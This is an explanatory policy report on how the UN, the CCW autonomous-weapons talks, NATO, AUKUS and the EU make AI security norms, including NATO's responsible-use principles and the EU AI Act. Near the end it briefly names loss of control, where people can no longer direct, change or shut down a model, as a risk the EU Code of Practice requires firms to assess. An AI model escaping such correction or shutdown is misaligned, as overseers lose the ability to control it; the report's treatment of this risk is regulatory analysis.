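# How alliances, regional organisations and coalitions make AI security commitments outside the United Nations

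## What AI security norms are and what the United Nations does about them

Governments make promises about artificial intelligence and security in many bodies besides the United Nations. NATO sets rules for how its members' forces use AI, and the European Union writes laws on it. Regional organisations in Asia, Africa and Latin America issue common positions, while the G7 and several series of summits gather pledges from governments and companies. Two newer groupings exist only because of AI: Pax Silica, a coalition on AI supply chain security that the United States launched in December 2025, and the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a China-led body founded in Shanghai in July 2026.

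Alliances, regional organisations and coalitions all work alongside the UN, where governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade and military AI more broadly since about 2023. Nearly every state is a UN member, but any one of them can block a decision in the UN's main forum on autonomous weapons. This is part of the reason so much of the work happens elsewhere.

### Norms, promises and law

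An AI security norm is a shared expectation about how states or companies should build, use or protect AI where national or international security is at stake. It can exist without a treaty. In 2019 governments meeting in Geneva agreed that humans must stay responsible for decisions to use weapons, because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines" (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, 2026). No state ratified a treaty saying this, but the same governments repeated the idea in a new report seven years later, again by general agreement.

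When governments write a norm down, they choose between a political commitment and a treaty. A political commitment, such as a declaration or a set of principles, is a promise that is not legally binding. States usually join one by endorsement, a public statement of support that creates no legal duty. A state joins a treaty by consenting to it, normally through ratification, and is then legally obliged to the other parties to comply.

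The United States argued for non-binding texts in a working paper of 4 November 2026, saying that governments can revise them as technology and military practice change and can apply them at once without waiting for ratification. (The fullest account of the paper and the conference it was written for is a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026).) But governments can drop a position as easily as they adopt it. The United States voted for a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons in 2024 and against its successor in 2025, a shift that Bruun and colleagues attribute partly to the change of administration. A government can also leave a treaty it has ratified, but it has to withdraw publicly.

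Treaties are weak in that they bind only the states that join them. In 1995 governments adopted a treaty banning blinding laser weapons, which people often cite as a ban on a weapon before anyone had used it. By May 2026 the treaty had 111 parties, according to 日本時事新聞.

Loose terms, such as "AI security" itself, make agreement harder still. At a conference that the UN Institute for Disarmament Research held in Geneva in March 2025, a Singaporean defence official named delegations' inconsistent terms as a concrete obstacle to building norms, according to *Benchmark I*, Afina and Mannsperger's account of the event.

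### Three problems under one name

AI security norms cover, among other things, how armed forces use AI. They use it for intelligence, logistics, training, cyber defence and advice to commanders, and some want to use it in weapons that fire without a human command. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. It need not contain any AI. Afina and Mannsperger cite the Goalkeeper, a gun system that Dutch warships have carried for almost 25 years. It shoots at incoming missiles largely on its own, using an ordinary optimisation algorithm. The debates about autonomous weapons and military AI therefore overlap only partly, and a rule for one can leave out much of the other.

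Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, raise a separate worry. Most are civilian products that companies build for ordinary customers, but they could help criminals or hostile governments, for example to break into computer networks or make a biological weapon. They might also cause harm if their makers lost control of them.

In the remaining case, the AI itself needs protection. Attackers can tamper with a system or copy a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model behaves. States also compete for advanced chips and the know-how to make them, and some restrict exports to keep both from rivals. Some states see these controls as protection, but Afina and Mannsperger report that the Chinese government sees them as containment of China's development.

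One model can raise all of these problems at once, since an army may buy the same product that a student uses and a spy wants to steal. The UN nevertheless divides its work on AI by user. Bruun and colleagues describe "a clear separation" between military AI and the global governance of civilian AI, with different meetings and mandates for each. Neither set of mandates is about protecting chips or model weights.

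### Military AI in the General Assembly

The UN discusses military AI in two main settings. In Geneva, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon, discuss autonomous weapons. In New York, all members of the General Assembly vote on resolutions about autonomous weapons and, since December 2024, about military AI in general. The Assembly decides by majority, so no single state can block a resolution, but its resolutions on these matters are only recommendations.

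In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239, its first on military AI as such. It asked the secretary-general, António Guterres, to collect states' views on uses of military AI other than autonomous weapons. Only 31 member states replied, compared with 73 for a similar earlier request about autonomous weapons. Bruun and colleagues take the gap as a sign that governments have thought longer about autonomous weapons than about other military uses of AI. States' concerns included shrinking time for targeting decisions, loss of human control and unintended escalation. The remedies they proposed included confidence-building measures, which are steps, such as exchanging information, that lower the risk of misunderstanding between states.

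When Guterres published the results in June 2025, he urged every nuclear-armed state to agree that humans, never machines, would decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and he asked governments to set up a dedicated and inclusive process on military AI. He also reported a complaint that the initiatives governments had started outside the UN, though useful, risked fragmenting the discussion and undermining efforts open to everyone. These initiatives included the US-led Political Declaration on military AI and the REAIM summits (Responsible AI in the Military Domain), which the Netherlands and South Korea began in 2023.

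The Assembly voted on both subjects again on 1 December 2025. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament and votes on drafts before the full Assembly does, considered autonomous weapons again on 29 October 2026.

| Text | Subject | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 80/57, December 2025 | Autonomous weapons | 164 | 6: Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | 7: Argentina, China, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye |
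| Resolution 80/58, December 2025 | Military AI in general | 167 | 5: Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | 5: Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua, Saudi Arabia |
| First Committee draft, October 2026 | Autonomous weapons | 163 | 5: Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | 9, including China |

The two votes on autonomous weapons had nearly the same totals, but the second request was stronger. In 2025 the Assembly asked CCW parties to finish their preparatory work "with a view to future negotiations". *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reported that the 2026 draft called on them to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". More than nine in ten of the states voting accepted this wording. That is weaker evidence of support for a treaty than it looks, because an "instrument" can be a treaty or a set of guidelines,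 and a state may vote for the word with either in mind.

Resolution 80/23, also from the 2025 session, deals with AI and nuclear weapons, the subject of Guterres's first request. In resolution 80/58, the Assembly partly met his second request by deciding to hold three days of informal exchanges on military AI in Geneva in June 2026, open to all states, regional organisations, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), academics, campaigners and companies. The remit was to "further share perspectives" on Guterres's conclusions and did not include drafting rules. Bruun and colleagues see the exchanges as a step towards a standing process, and think Geneva was chosen to draw on the expertise built up there during ten years of talks on autonomous weapons.

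The Security Council has also discussed AI in formal meetings convened by the United Kingdom in 2023, the United States in 2024 and South Korea in September 2025. South Korea did not seek a decision from its meeting, where members exchanged views on misuse and loss of control.

### The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

The Assembly created two bodies for civilian AI in August 2025, in a resolution adopted without a vote. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, whom Guterres recommended and the Assembly appointed early in 2026. Their reports on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI should be relevant to policy but may not prescribe it. Bruun and colleagues value the panel for giving governments an independent picture of a technology that a few powerful states and corporations otherwise describe for them.

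The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting of governments and other interested parties. Guterres launched it in New York in September 2025, promising every country "a seat at the table of AI", and it met in July 2026. Participants discuss cooperation, compare practices and consider how AI can serve the UN's development goals.

The panel and the Dialogue have mandates for non-military AI only, so a defence ministry's use of a frontier model is outside their scope. The panel can report on dangerous capabilities in such models and the Dialogue can discuss them, but the Assembly did not give either body the job of negotiating limits. In the UN's work on AI and security, only the talks on autonomous weapons have come close to producing a binding rule.

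### Ten years of talks on autonomous weapons

A Group of Governmental Experts, open to all CCW parties, has led those talks since 2017. It decides by consensus, so any participating state can block a decision. In 2023 the parties gave the group three years to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (CCW, 2025), which left open whether the instrument would be binding.

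The group met for ten days a year to work through a draft that its Dutch chair called a rolling text and revised after each reading. Much of the argument was about definitions. China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping the word "lethal" in the description of the weapons. Most other states wanted it out, because lethality depends on how someone uses a weapon and the word might leave a loophole for systems that injure people or damage property. India, Japan and Singapore wanted to cover only weapons that identify, select and engage a target. New Zealand, Panama, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and others replied that selecting a target already includes identifying it, and that the extra verb could make the definition too narrow. As Bruun and colleagues point out, these arguments were about which existing and planned weapons a future rule would cover.

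States disagreed more deeply about human control. By 2025 most had accepted the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment". Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC held that international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, already implicitly requires such control. The United States held that control and judgment are good ways to comply with the law but not legal duties themselves. A new treaty would mostly spell out existing obligations if Austria is right, but would create new ones if the United States is right.

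The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, the chair told delegates afterwards in remarks that the United Nations transcribed. According to 日本時事新聞, the report describes the weapons as systems that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator stepping in, and leaves out cases where the person planning or carrying out an attack decides the specific target and the timing. It lists measures for staying within the law:

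- a responsible human chain of command and control
- limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the scale of an operation
- a way to switch the weapon off where feasible
- safeguards against biased data and against operators' habit of trusting the machine too much

The ICRC complained that the experts had agreed on little beyond general principles. The final text lacked two bans it wanted, one on autonomous weapons that target people and one on those whose behaviour nobody can predict. The ICRC said the second ban had wide support.

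Meanwhile the number of states ready to negotiate had grown. In September 2025 Brazil, speaking for 42 CCW parties, called for negotiations based on the rolling text but did not say whether the result should be legally binding. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF) recorded a rise in support from over 40 states to over 70 within one week of the group's spring session in 2026, after a group of African states joined the call. By August the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 CCW parties among the supporters.

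### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The CCW's 128 parties were due to settle the next mandate at a review conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. Three proposals circulated beforehand. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiation in 2027 and a draft protocol, the CCW's form of binding agreement, by the end of that year. The United States wanted a non-binding text, with a first version by the end of 2029 and a report to the next review conference in 2031. It argued that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits and that autonomous functions, properly used, can reduce the danger to civilians. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, drafted a middle option with 15 days of negotiation a year and a draft protocol by 2028.

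Russia used the veto before the parties could discuss anything of substance. Diplomats had expected it to object to the long-standing practice of letting observers, including the European Union, speak, according to *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026). On the Monday, Russia refused to accept the agenda. The parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. They got around the veto by continuing informally behind closed doors, without the observers, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026), which cites reporting by Politico. Procedure had already cut short the parties' previous annual meeting, which lasted 31 minutes and skipped the general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors the talks.

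A clear majority backed Schialer's proposal early in the week. Løvold (2026) traced what happened to the proposal's wording after that in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*.

| When | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| 23 October | Negotiate a "draft protocol" by 2028 |
| Thursday 19 November, evening | The same text in square brackets, the mark of disputed wording, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
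| Friday, afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | A plain "protocol"; then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol"; then an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

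Replacing "protocol" with "instrument" meant that the result might not bind any state, whereas a protocol binds those that ratify it. Dropping "prohibitions and restrictions" removed a requirement about what the experts' text had to contain. Replacing "negotiate" with "elaborate" meant working out a document rather than bargaining towards commitments. By two in the morning the majority had already stopped insisting on a binding result, but Russia still refused, reportedly over "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Its head of delegation is said to have told others that he had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. The states reached a deal at 4:30.

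Russia argued, according to the legal news service Jurist, that existing humanitarian law already governs these weapons and that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Two EU diplomats told Politico that the United States, the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan, Türkiye and Israel also resisted binding rules. France proposed a hybrid of binding and non-binding parts, and Germany proposed an "international instrument" in place of a protocol. The final document records none of these positions, names no objector and gives no reasons, so the public record of who blocked what comes from reporters and from diplomats, most of whom spoke anonymously.

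The size of the defeated majority depends on the question. Stop Killer Robots' headline, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, is firmer than Jurist's description of the same 98 states as "supporting or open to" negotiating one. Either way, the number is well below the 163 states that had voted for an "instrument" three weeks earlier. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria softened their positions in the last hours because they feared leaving with nothing. That fear is reasonable under a consensus rule, because the states that want no new rule can accept a failed conference and so can wait.

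### What the experts must do by 2028

The expert group now has two years to write an instrument setting out which principles and requirements of humanitarian law apply to autonomous weapons and how states should put them into practice. It must also consider whether that law needs codifying or developing. Its report, due at the parties' annual meeting in 2028, must recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. 日本時事新聞 reports that the group will meet from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September 2027, and that the chair will give a progress briefing that November.

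Switzerland, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward". This is partly justified, because the experts only collected elements of an instrument under the old mandate and now have to write the instrument itself. Løvold, whose newsletter favours a treaty, concludes that Russia and the United States got what they had sought. He is right about the veto, since the experts must work and report by consensus and one state can therefore block a recommendation for a protocol in 2028. Even if the experts recommended one, the parties would still have to agree on it. But the United States got only part of what it wanted. It got the ten meeting days a year it had asked for, but it had also wanted a non-binding text and five years to write it. The new mandate keeps the 2028 deadline from Schialer's draft and still allows a binding protocol.

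The underlying dispute is whether to keep the consensus rule. Japan told the UN in 2024 that rules on these weapons will work only if the states with advanced technology take part, so all of them must agree. A protocol without the United States, Russia and China would restrict its members' weapons but not those of the states outside it. Critics answer that a rule every military power can accept will forbid nothing those powers want to do. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, called the November text "an empty agreement". The convention's parties banned blinding lasers by consensus in 1995, which supports keeping the rule, but they have not adopted a protocol since 2003, which supports the critics. One plausible reading is that consensus works for weapons that no major army relies on yet. If so, it would be harder to reach on autonomous weapons, which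 campaigners say armies have already tested or used in Ukraine and Gaza.

Treaty supporters could instead turn to the General Assembly, where a majority is enough, or leave the UN altogether, as governments did for the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions. Bruun and colleagues found that most states still preferred the CCW in 2025, though they expected that preference to depend on what the CCW delivered in 2026. Diplomats use the term "forum shopping" for choosing the body most likely to give the result one wants.

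What a government gets from any such body depends on who may join, whether outsiders may speak, and whether the body decides by majority, by consensus or on the terms of one leading member. It also depends on whether the body produces a treaty, a declaration or a technical standard, whether anyone checks that members have kept their promises, and what the text leaves out. Agreements and laws often exclude military or national security uses of AI through a clause called a national security exemption, which can remove the uses that prompted the talks.

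## How NATO and AUKUS set rules for military AI

NATO's 32 member states decide by consensus, as the CCW's parties do. Officials usually agree on a draft in committee and circulate it with a deadline, and the draft takes effect if no government objects by then. In October 2021, when NATO had 30 members, their defence ministers endorsed an AI strategy containing six Principles of Responsible Use.

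Agreement was easier than in Geneva partly because of who was in the room. A state joins NATO only if every existing member accepts it, so Russia had no veto. The principles also asked little that was new. NATO presented them as resting on "existing and widely accepted ethical, legal, and policy commitments" and noted that some allies already had national principles. In short, they are:

- lawfulness: AI use follows national and international law, including humanitarian and human rights law where they apply
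- responsibility and accountability: people use judgment and care, and a human is clearly responsible
- explainability and traceability: people can understand the system and review its methods and sources
- reliability: the system has defined uses and passes tests for them throughout its life
- governability: operators can detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off
- bias mitigation: developers act to reduce unintended bias in systems and data

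The principles apply to every kind of military AI, from translation tools to targeting aids. Three of them use the word "appropriate", calling for appropriate judgment, appropriately understandable systems and appropriate interaction between humans and machines. Because the word is so vague, 30 governments with different policies can agree to these requirements, but engineers cannot test whether a system meets them.

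### Turning a principle into a test

The governability principle requires that people be able to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour. If a company were building a small drone to search an area for vehicles and report them to an operator, its engineers would first have to list what counts as unintended, such as leaving the assigned area or continuing to search after losing radio contact.

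They then write a numerical requirement for each item. The operator's stop command must end the search within two seconds at any point in the flight. If the drone loses contact for ten seconds, it must stop by itself and return.

A test team flies the drone under jamming, in bad weather and with faulty satellite navigation. If the stop command works in all 300 trials, the team can be about 95% confident that it fails less than once in 100 uses. A command that failed once in 100 uses would pass all 300 trials only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The result holds only if the trials resemble real use. A software update can also invalidate the result, which is one reason NATO applies the principles over a system's whole life.

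The principle leaves each ally to set the time limit, the number of trials and who may waive a failed test, though these details determine much of the policy. A two-second limit may be fine for a surveillance drone but far too long for an armed one. If two allies set different rules, one army may refuse to operate the other's drone.

### The Review Board and its unfinished standard

In October 2022 NATO defence ministers endorsed a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board to produce toolkits and good practices for responsible AI, along with a certification standard. Each ally nominates one member, who may come from government, universities, companies or civil society.

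The certification standard is to be a process standard, which covers the steps a team takes rather than the score a system reaches. The drone's makers might have to show that they had set and tested a time limit for the stop command, but they might still be able to choose the limit themselves.

When the Board first met, on 7 February 2023, NATO (2023) announced that the standard would be complete by the end of that year. NATO has not reported finishing it, and the alliance's history and guide, *Innovation and technology adoption*, updated on 9 November 2026, records only the start of the work. Unless NATO has issued the standard without announcing it, the standard is almost three years late. *Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO*, a presentation by a NATO adviser (Nguyen, 2024), offers a partial explanation, listing among the main challenges that technology was outpacing the development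 of rules and standards.

In the meantime, NATO's own bodies use self-assessment, in which the people leading an AI project periodically judge whether it follows the principles. They know the system best, but they also want it to go ahead. NATO has also instructed the Board not to raise "unnecessary barriers to adopting AI at the speed of relevance".

### The 2024 revision and the Ankara summit

NATO leaders endorsed a revised AI strategy in Washington in July 2024, largely because of generative AI. NATO released only a summary at the time, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024). The six principles did not change, and the additions NATO described were mostly practical. Allies would take measurable steps to bring AI into their forces through NATO's defence planning process, which sets targets for the military capabilities each ally should provide.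 They would also build the main parts of an alliance-wide system for testing AI, including verification (checking that a system meets its specification) and validation (checking that it does what its users need).

The revised strategy also calls for responsible adoption to reflect the General Assembly's "landmark resolution on AI". This is probably the March 2024 resolution, which covers only non-military AI.

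Since then NATO leaders have concentrated on speed. At The Hague in 2025 they endorsed a plan to bring new technology into allied forces within 24 months. At Ankara in July 2026 they agreed, as NATO (2026) reported, to invest over $40 billion in counter-drone capabilities over five years. They also endorsed a package to help newer suppliers expand production. The only mention of AI in NATO's *Ankara Summit Declaration* is that allies are "adopting powerful AI models", with nothing about the principles. The omission suggests that finishing the certification standard was not a priority for the leaders. It did not repeal the principles, since a declaration of six paragraphs leaves out most of NATO's policies.

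### Standards, testing and procurement

A NATO rule gains force when an ally or a company must meet it to get something it wants. NATO's traditional instrument is the standardization agreement, in which allies commit to implementing a common technical or procedural standard, such as one for ammunition or aerial refuelling. Each ally decides whether to ratify an agreement and may enter reservations.

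NATO has more leverage over its members through computer networks. In its Alliance Digital Strategy of January, NATO (2026) only advises member states on how to run their own digital systems, but the advice becomes mandatory when a state joins the shared network for a NATO-led operation. A government that wants its forces in the operation has to comply.

NATO's requirements are much firmer on compatibility than on responsible use. National systems that support forces assigned to NATO's supreme commander "shall comply" with agreed interoperability standards. On AI, NATO says it will promote and accelerate wide use "with consideration for" its principles of responsible use. The strategy's performance indicators include gains in operational effectiveness from AI, but none measures whether anyone follows the principles.

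Officers and engineers from NATO countries and from partners outside the alliance work together on compatibility, as they did at a May 2026 interoperability event in Istanbul described by NATO's communications and information agency (NCIA, 2026). A partner can therefore adopt NATO's technical practices without having had a vote on its principles.

NATO also has places to test equipment. By March 2024 DIANA, its accelerator for defence start-ups, had a network of 182 test centres in 28 allied countries. In March 2026 a NATO range in Latvia began its first test campaign for uncrewed systems. These facilities could run trials like those of the imaginary drone, but without a common standard each has to decide for itself what counts as a pass on responsible use.

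NATO can also spread its rules through purchasing and investment. The counter-drone programme announced in Ankara will include a marketplace for systems that NATO has tested and found compatible. A manufacturer that wants to sell there will have to pass NATO's tests, whatever its own government requires. The NATO Innovation Fund's *NIF Responsible Investment Strategy 2026* (2026) cites the principles as a guide for the fund, which has €1 billion from 24 allies to invest in start-ups. A start-up could first encounter the principles when an investor asks about them.

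### NATO buys a command system

On 25 March 2025 NATO bought Maven Smart System NATO, an AI-enabled command system, from the American company Palantir. The system combines intelligence from many sources and helps commanders with planning and targeting. The purchase took six months from the first outline of the requirement and was one of the fastest in the alliance's history, according to NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025). The system reached full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026, according to the Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026).

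NATO's Security Accreditation Board separately cleared Maven to run on the alliance's classified network. Accreditation concerns the security of the network and its information, so a system could pass and still give a commander bad advice about a target. Neither announcement mentions the Principles of Responsible Use, though NATO may have carried out a self-assessment and kept it internal. Even so, the alliance took about 21 months to specify, buy and fully field a system used for targeting, while its standard for responsible AI was still unfinished after 45 months.

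Maven can enforce one kind of rule very well, the limits an ally attaches to the use of intelligence it shares. AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, reported the example of an image tagged "not for targeting". With email, the ally has to trust every recipient to respect the tag, whereas software can apply the restriction automatically. The state that owns the data sets a precise rule, but that rule protects the state's control over its intelligence and only indirectly limits what NATO may attack.

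### Where NATO's principles stop

The principles formally apply to what allies do nationally. "Allies and NATO commit" to them for the AI they develop and consider deploying, and NATO calls them a baseline. But the commitment is political, and the procedures for following it up apply only to NATO's own bodies. Allies may use the Review Board's tools nationally, but the Board has no mandate to inspect a national system or hear a complaint about one. EU law does not provide this oversight in the 23 states that belong to both organisations, because the EU's AI Act excludes military uses.

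One example is the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, which was not a NATO operation. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) reported that Palantir's Maven system helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

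The United States had endorsed principles on reliability, traceability and human responsibility that are directly relevant to such a strike. No NATO body is responsible for determining whether the United States followed them, so that question is left to American investigators, courts and voters.

Better enforcement would not be enough if the principles are too easy to satisfy. *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”* (Küsters and Conradie, 2026) examines AI-enabled targeting in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran, and argues that the main failure lies in human oversight rather than technology. A human formally approves each decision, but pressure to act, trust in the machine and the opacity of the system leave the approval with little substance. NATO's requirement of "clear human responsibility" is open to this criticism, since recording the name of the person who approved a decision could satisfy it. A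 more demanding test would be to plant wrong recommendations in an exercise and count how many of them the operators reject.

### AUKUS and shared machines

Unlike NATO, AUKUS, a pact that Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States announced in September 2021, has cooperated on AI mainly by building and testing technology. The first part of the pact covers nuclear-powered submarines for Australia. Under the second, the three states develop other advanced military technology together, including AI and autonomous systems. Outside the pact, all three have endorsed the US-led Political Declaration on military AI, and their cyber security agencies write joint guidance on protecting AI systems.

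AUKUS held its first joint AI trial in April 2023 at Upavon in southern England. The UK Ministry of Defence reported that more than 70 military and civilian staff and contractors took part. Drones and ground vehicles from the three countries worked as a group to detect and track military targets. The teams retrained AI models while the aircraft were flying and exchanged models between countries. Later that year, in South Australia, the three countries tested whether robotic vehicles could complete their missions under electronic attack, including interference with their navigation. In December 2023 the three defence ministers announced that their P-8A patrol aircraft would run common algorithms to process data from each country's sonobuoys, the floating sensors that listen for submarines.

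Countries have to agree on many details before they can exchange an AI model. For a British drone to use an Australian model, engineers from both countries have to settle what counts as a "tank" in the training data, what a confidence score of 80% means, and at what score the drone alerts its operator. They also have to decide which tests a retrained model must pass before the drone switches to it.

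That last decision is a safety rule, even if the engineers think of it as an interface. If the British drone accepts a new model only after an operator approves it, anyone supplying models for the drone must build in that approval step. This creates a norm about human control without a minister signing a declaration.

Norms built into a shared technical arrangement can be hard to drop, because leaving means rewriting software, repeating tests and retraining crews. By contrast, the United States reversed its General Assembly vote on autonomous weapons between 2024 and 2025 without having to rebuild anything. But a shared arrangement would spread a bad rule as easily as a good one. If the common interface had no approval step, all three AUKUS forces might end up without one. The partner with the largest programme is likely to have the most influence over the design, and legislators and the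 public may never see the specifications.

National law also limits how widely such a norm can spread. American export controls long required licences for much of the technology that AUKUS partners wanted to share. In August 2024 the US government exempted much of its defence trade with Australia and the United Kingdom from this requirement, but it kept a list of technologies that still need licences.

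### How useful the rules are, and to whom

Alliances arguably make the most usable norms for military AI. Their members already share commands, exercises and test ranges, so they find out quickly when a rule does not work. They can also show each other classified test results that they would never show Russia or China. A force that does not meet the alliance's technical standards cannot connect to its network, which is a milder penalty than expulsion and a more credible one than a protest.

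The record supports this claim for rules on compatibility, security and data handling, but much less for rules that limit the use of AI. Every ally loses if two command systems cannot exchange information, so each has its own reason to follow a compatibility rule. An ally that limits its use of AI in targeting may see only a disadvantage to itself, and NATO has left that kind of rule to self-assessment and national policy.

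Rivals have no say in any of these rules and may read them as preparation for war. NATO says openly that it expects the Review Board's work to help deliver "a qualitative advantage relative to strategic competitors and potential adversaries". A Russian or Chinese planner would be right to conclude that responsible AI is meant to help NATO fight better, because a drone that works reliably is both safer and more effective. China's foreign ministry said within a day of the AUKUS announcement that the pact would intensify the arms race, although its complaint was mainly about the submarines.

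Such suspicion could matter in a crisis. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank that studied AI and escalation with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist, warned that AI's speed and opacity leave more room for misperception and miscalculation. A rival that sees a group of NATO drones change course cannot know whether a commander ordered the change.

Defenders of alliance rules can argue that a weapon its operators can stop is less likely to start a war by accident, whatever the other side believes. Their argument that published principles give outsiders something to hold NATO to is weaker, because outsiders can hold it to very little while its certification standard is unpublished and its projects assess themselves. Steps that might reassure a rival, such as giving notice before exercises with autonomous weapons or agreeing on signals to call them off, would need the rival's cooperation,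 and neither NATO nor AUKUS gives Russia or China a place to negotiate them.

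## How the European Union and the Council of Europe make binding law

The European Union can fine a company for breaking a rule about AI, which neither NATO nor the UN can do. The Council of Europe, a separate human rights organisation with 46 member states, has written the first binding treaty on AI, though it is not yet in force. Neither the EU's rules nor the treaty covers military AI.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes EU laws on the internal market. The elected European Parliament and the Council of the EU must then both approve them. The 27 governments vote in the Council of the EU, which is separate from the Council of Europe. Approval there requires the votes of at least 55% of the states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population, so no single government has a veto. This procedure produced the AI Act, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation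 (EU) 2024/1689* (2024).

Much of the EU's AI Act is product safety law. It bans a few uses of AI and sets conditions for high-risk ones, such as hiring or border control. Most of its security measures are in the rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks.

### Models with systemic risk

The strictest of those rules apply to models with systemic risk, which in EU law means the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced general-purpose models. *Article 55* on artificialintelligenceact.eu defines this risk to include foreseeable harm to "public security" as well as to public health, safety and fundamental rights.

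A model belongs in this category if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that it is equivalent to one that does. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the law presumes such capabilities when training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. Engineers usually estimate this total as six times the number of weights in the model times the number of pieces of text in its training data. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 17 trillion pieces of text would take about 1.02 × 10²⁵ operations, just above the threshold. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of a training run of this size at tens of millions of euros.

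The threshold is convenient as a legal test because a company can count operations before anyone has tested the model. It is a less reliable guide to danger because training methods improve. If the computation needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, then after two years a company could match a model at the threshold with about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations and escape the presumption. The Commission can respond by designating a particular model, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, or by changing the threshold, which was still 10²⁵ operations in July 2026.

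### Reaching companies through the market

Article 55 of the Act requires the companies that provide these models to evaluate them, to assess and reduce systemic risks, and to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies. They must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyber attack, which makes the Act one of the few laws anywhere that oblige a company to guard its model's weights.

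The law applies to any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, as the European Commission's *Scope and objectives* explains. A Californian company that sells a hospital in Lyon access to its model has to evaluate the model under European law, even if all its engineers and data centres are in the United States. It can avoid this duty by staying out of the EU market, but it would give up access to about 450 million people. Companies generally train one frontier model and sell it everywhere, so the tests they run to comply with EU law also benefit customers elsewhere, which legal scholars call the Brussels effect.

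The effect is weaker when a company can easily do without European customers. Meta withheld a version of its Llama model from the EU in 2024, blaming unpredictable regulation. The effect is also weaker for models whose weights anyone can download. The Commission can order a company to stop offering such a model in the EU, but it cannot delete the copies that people already have.

### The Code of Practice, step by step

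Engineers need more detail than an instruction to "assess and mitigate" risks to know which tests to run. Independent experts appointed by the Commission set out that detail in a Code of Practice, which they finished in July 2025. The experts who led the drafting of its safety and security chapter call the Code "a voluntary tool" in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

Companies can choose whether to sign the Code, but they must comply with the Act either way. A company that signs can use the Code to show that it complies. One that does not sign must show the Commission another adequate way of complying, according to Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*. No law of this kind backs the G7's code of conduct for AI companies.

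For example, a company about to release a model that is very good at writing software first needs a safety and security framework under the chapter. This document sets out how the company will judge risks, who is responsible for them and when a risk becomes unacceptable.

It then identifies the risks of this particular model. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, lists four that every company must always consider:

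- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk, for example a model that talks a novice through steps that used to need an expert
- cyber offence, where the model helps attackers mount sophisticated attacks on a large scale
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model
- harmful manipulation, where someone uses the model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers

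The company must also look for other risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* notes that the company must consider the model's tendencies and access to tools as well as its abilities. A model that can write software is more dangerous if it also has an internet connection and passwords.

The Code requires the company to write a scenario for each risk of how the harm could happen, according to an analysis by ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI. One scenario might be that a criminal gang uses the model to find a flaw in hospital software and locks the records of 50 hospitals in a weekend.

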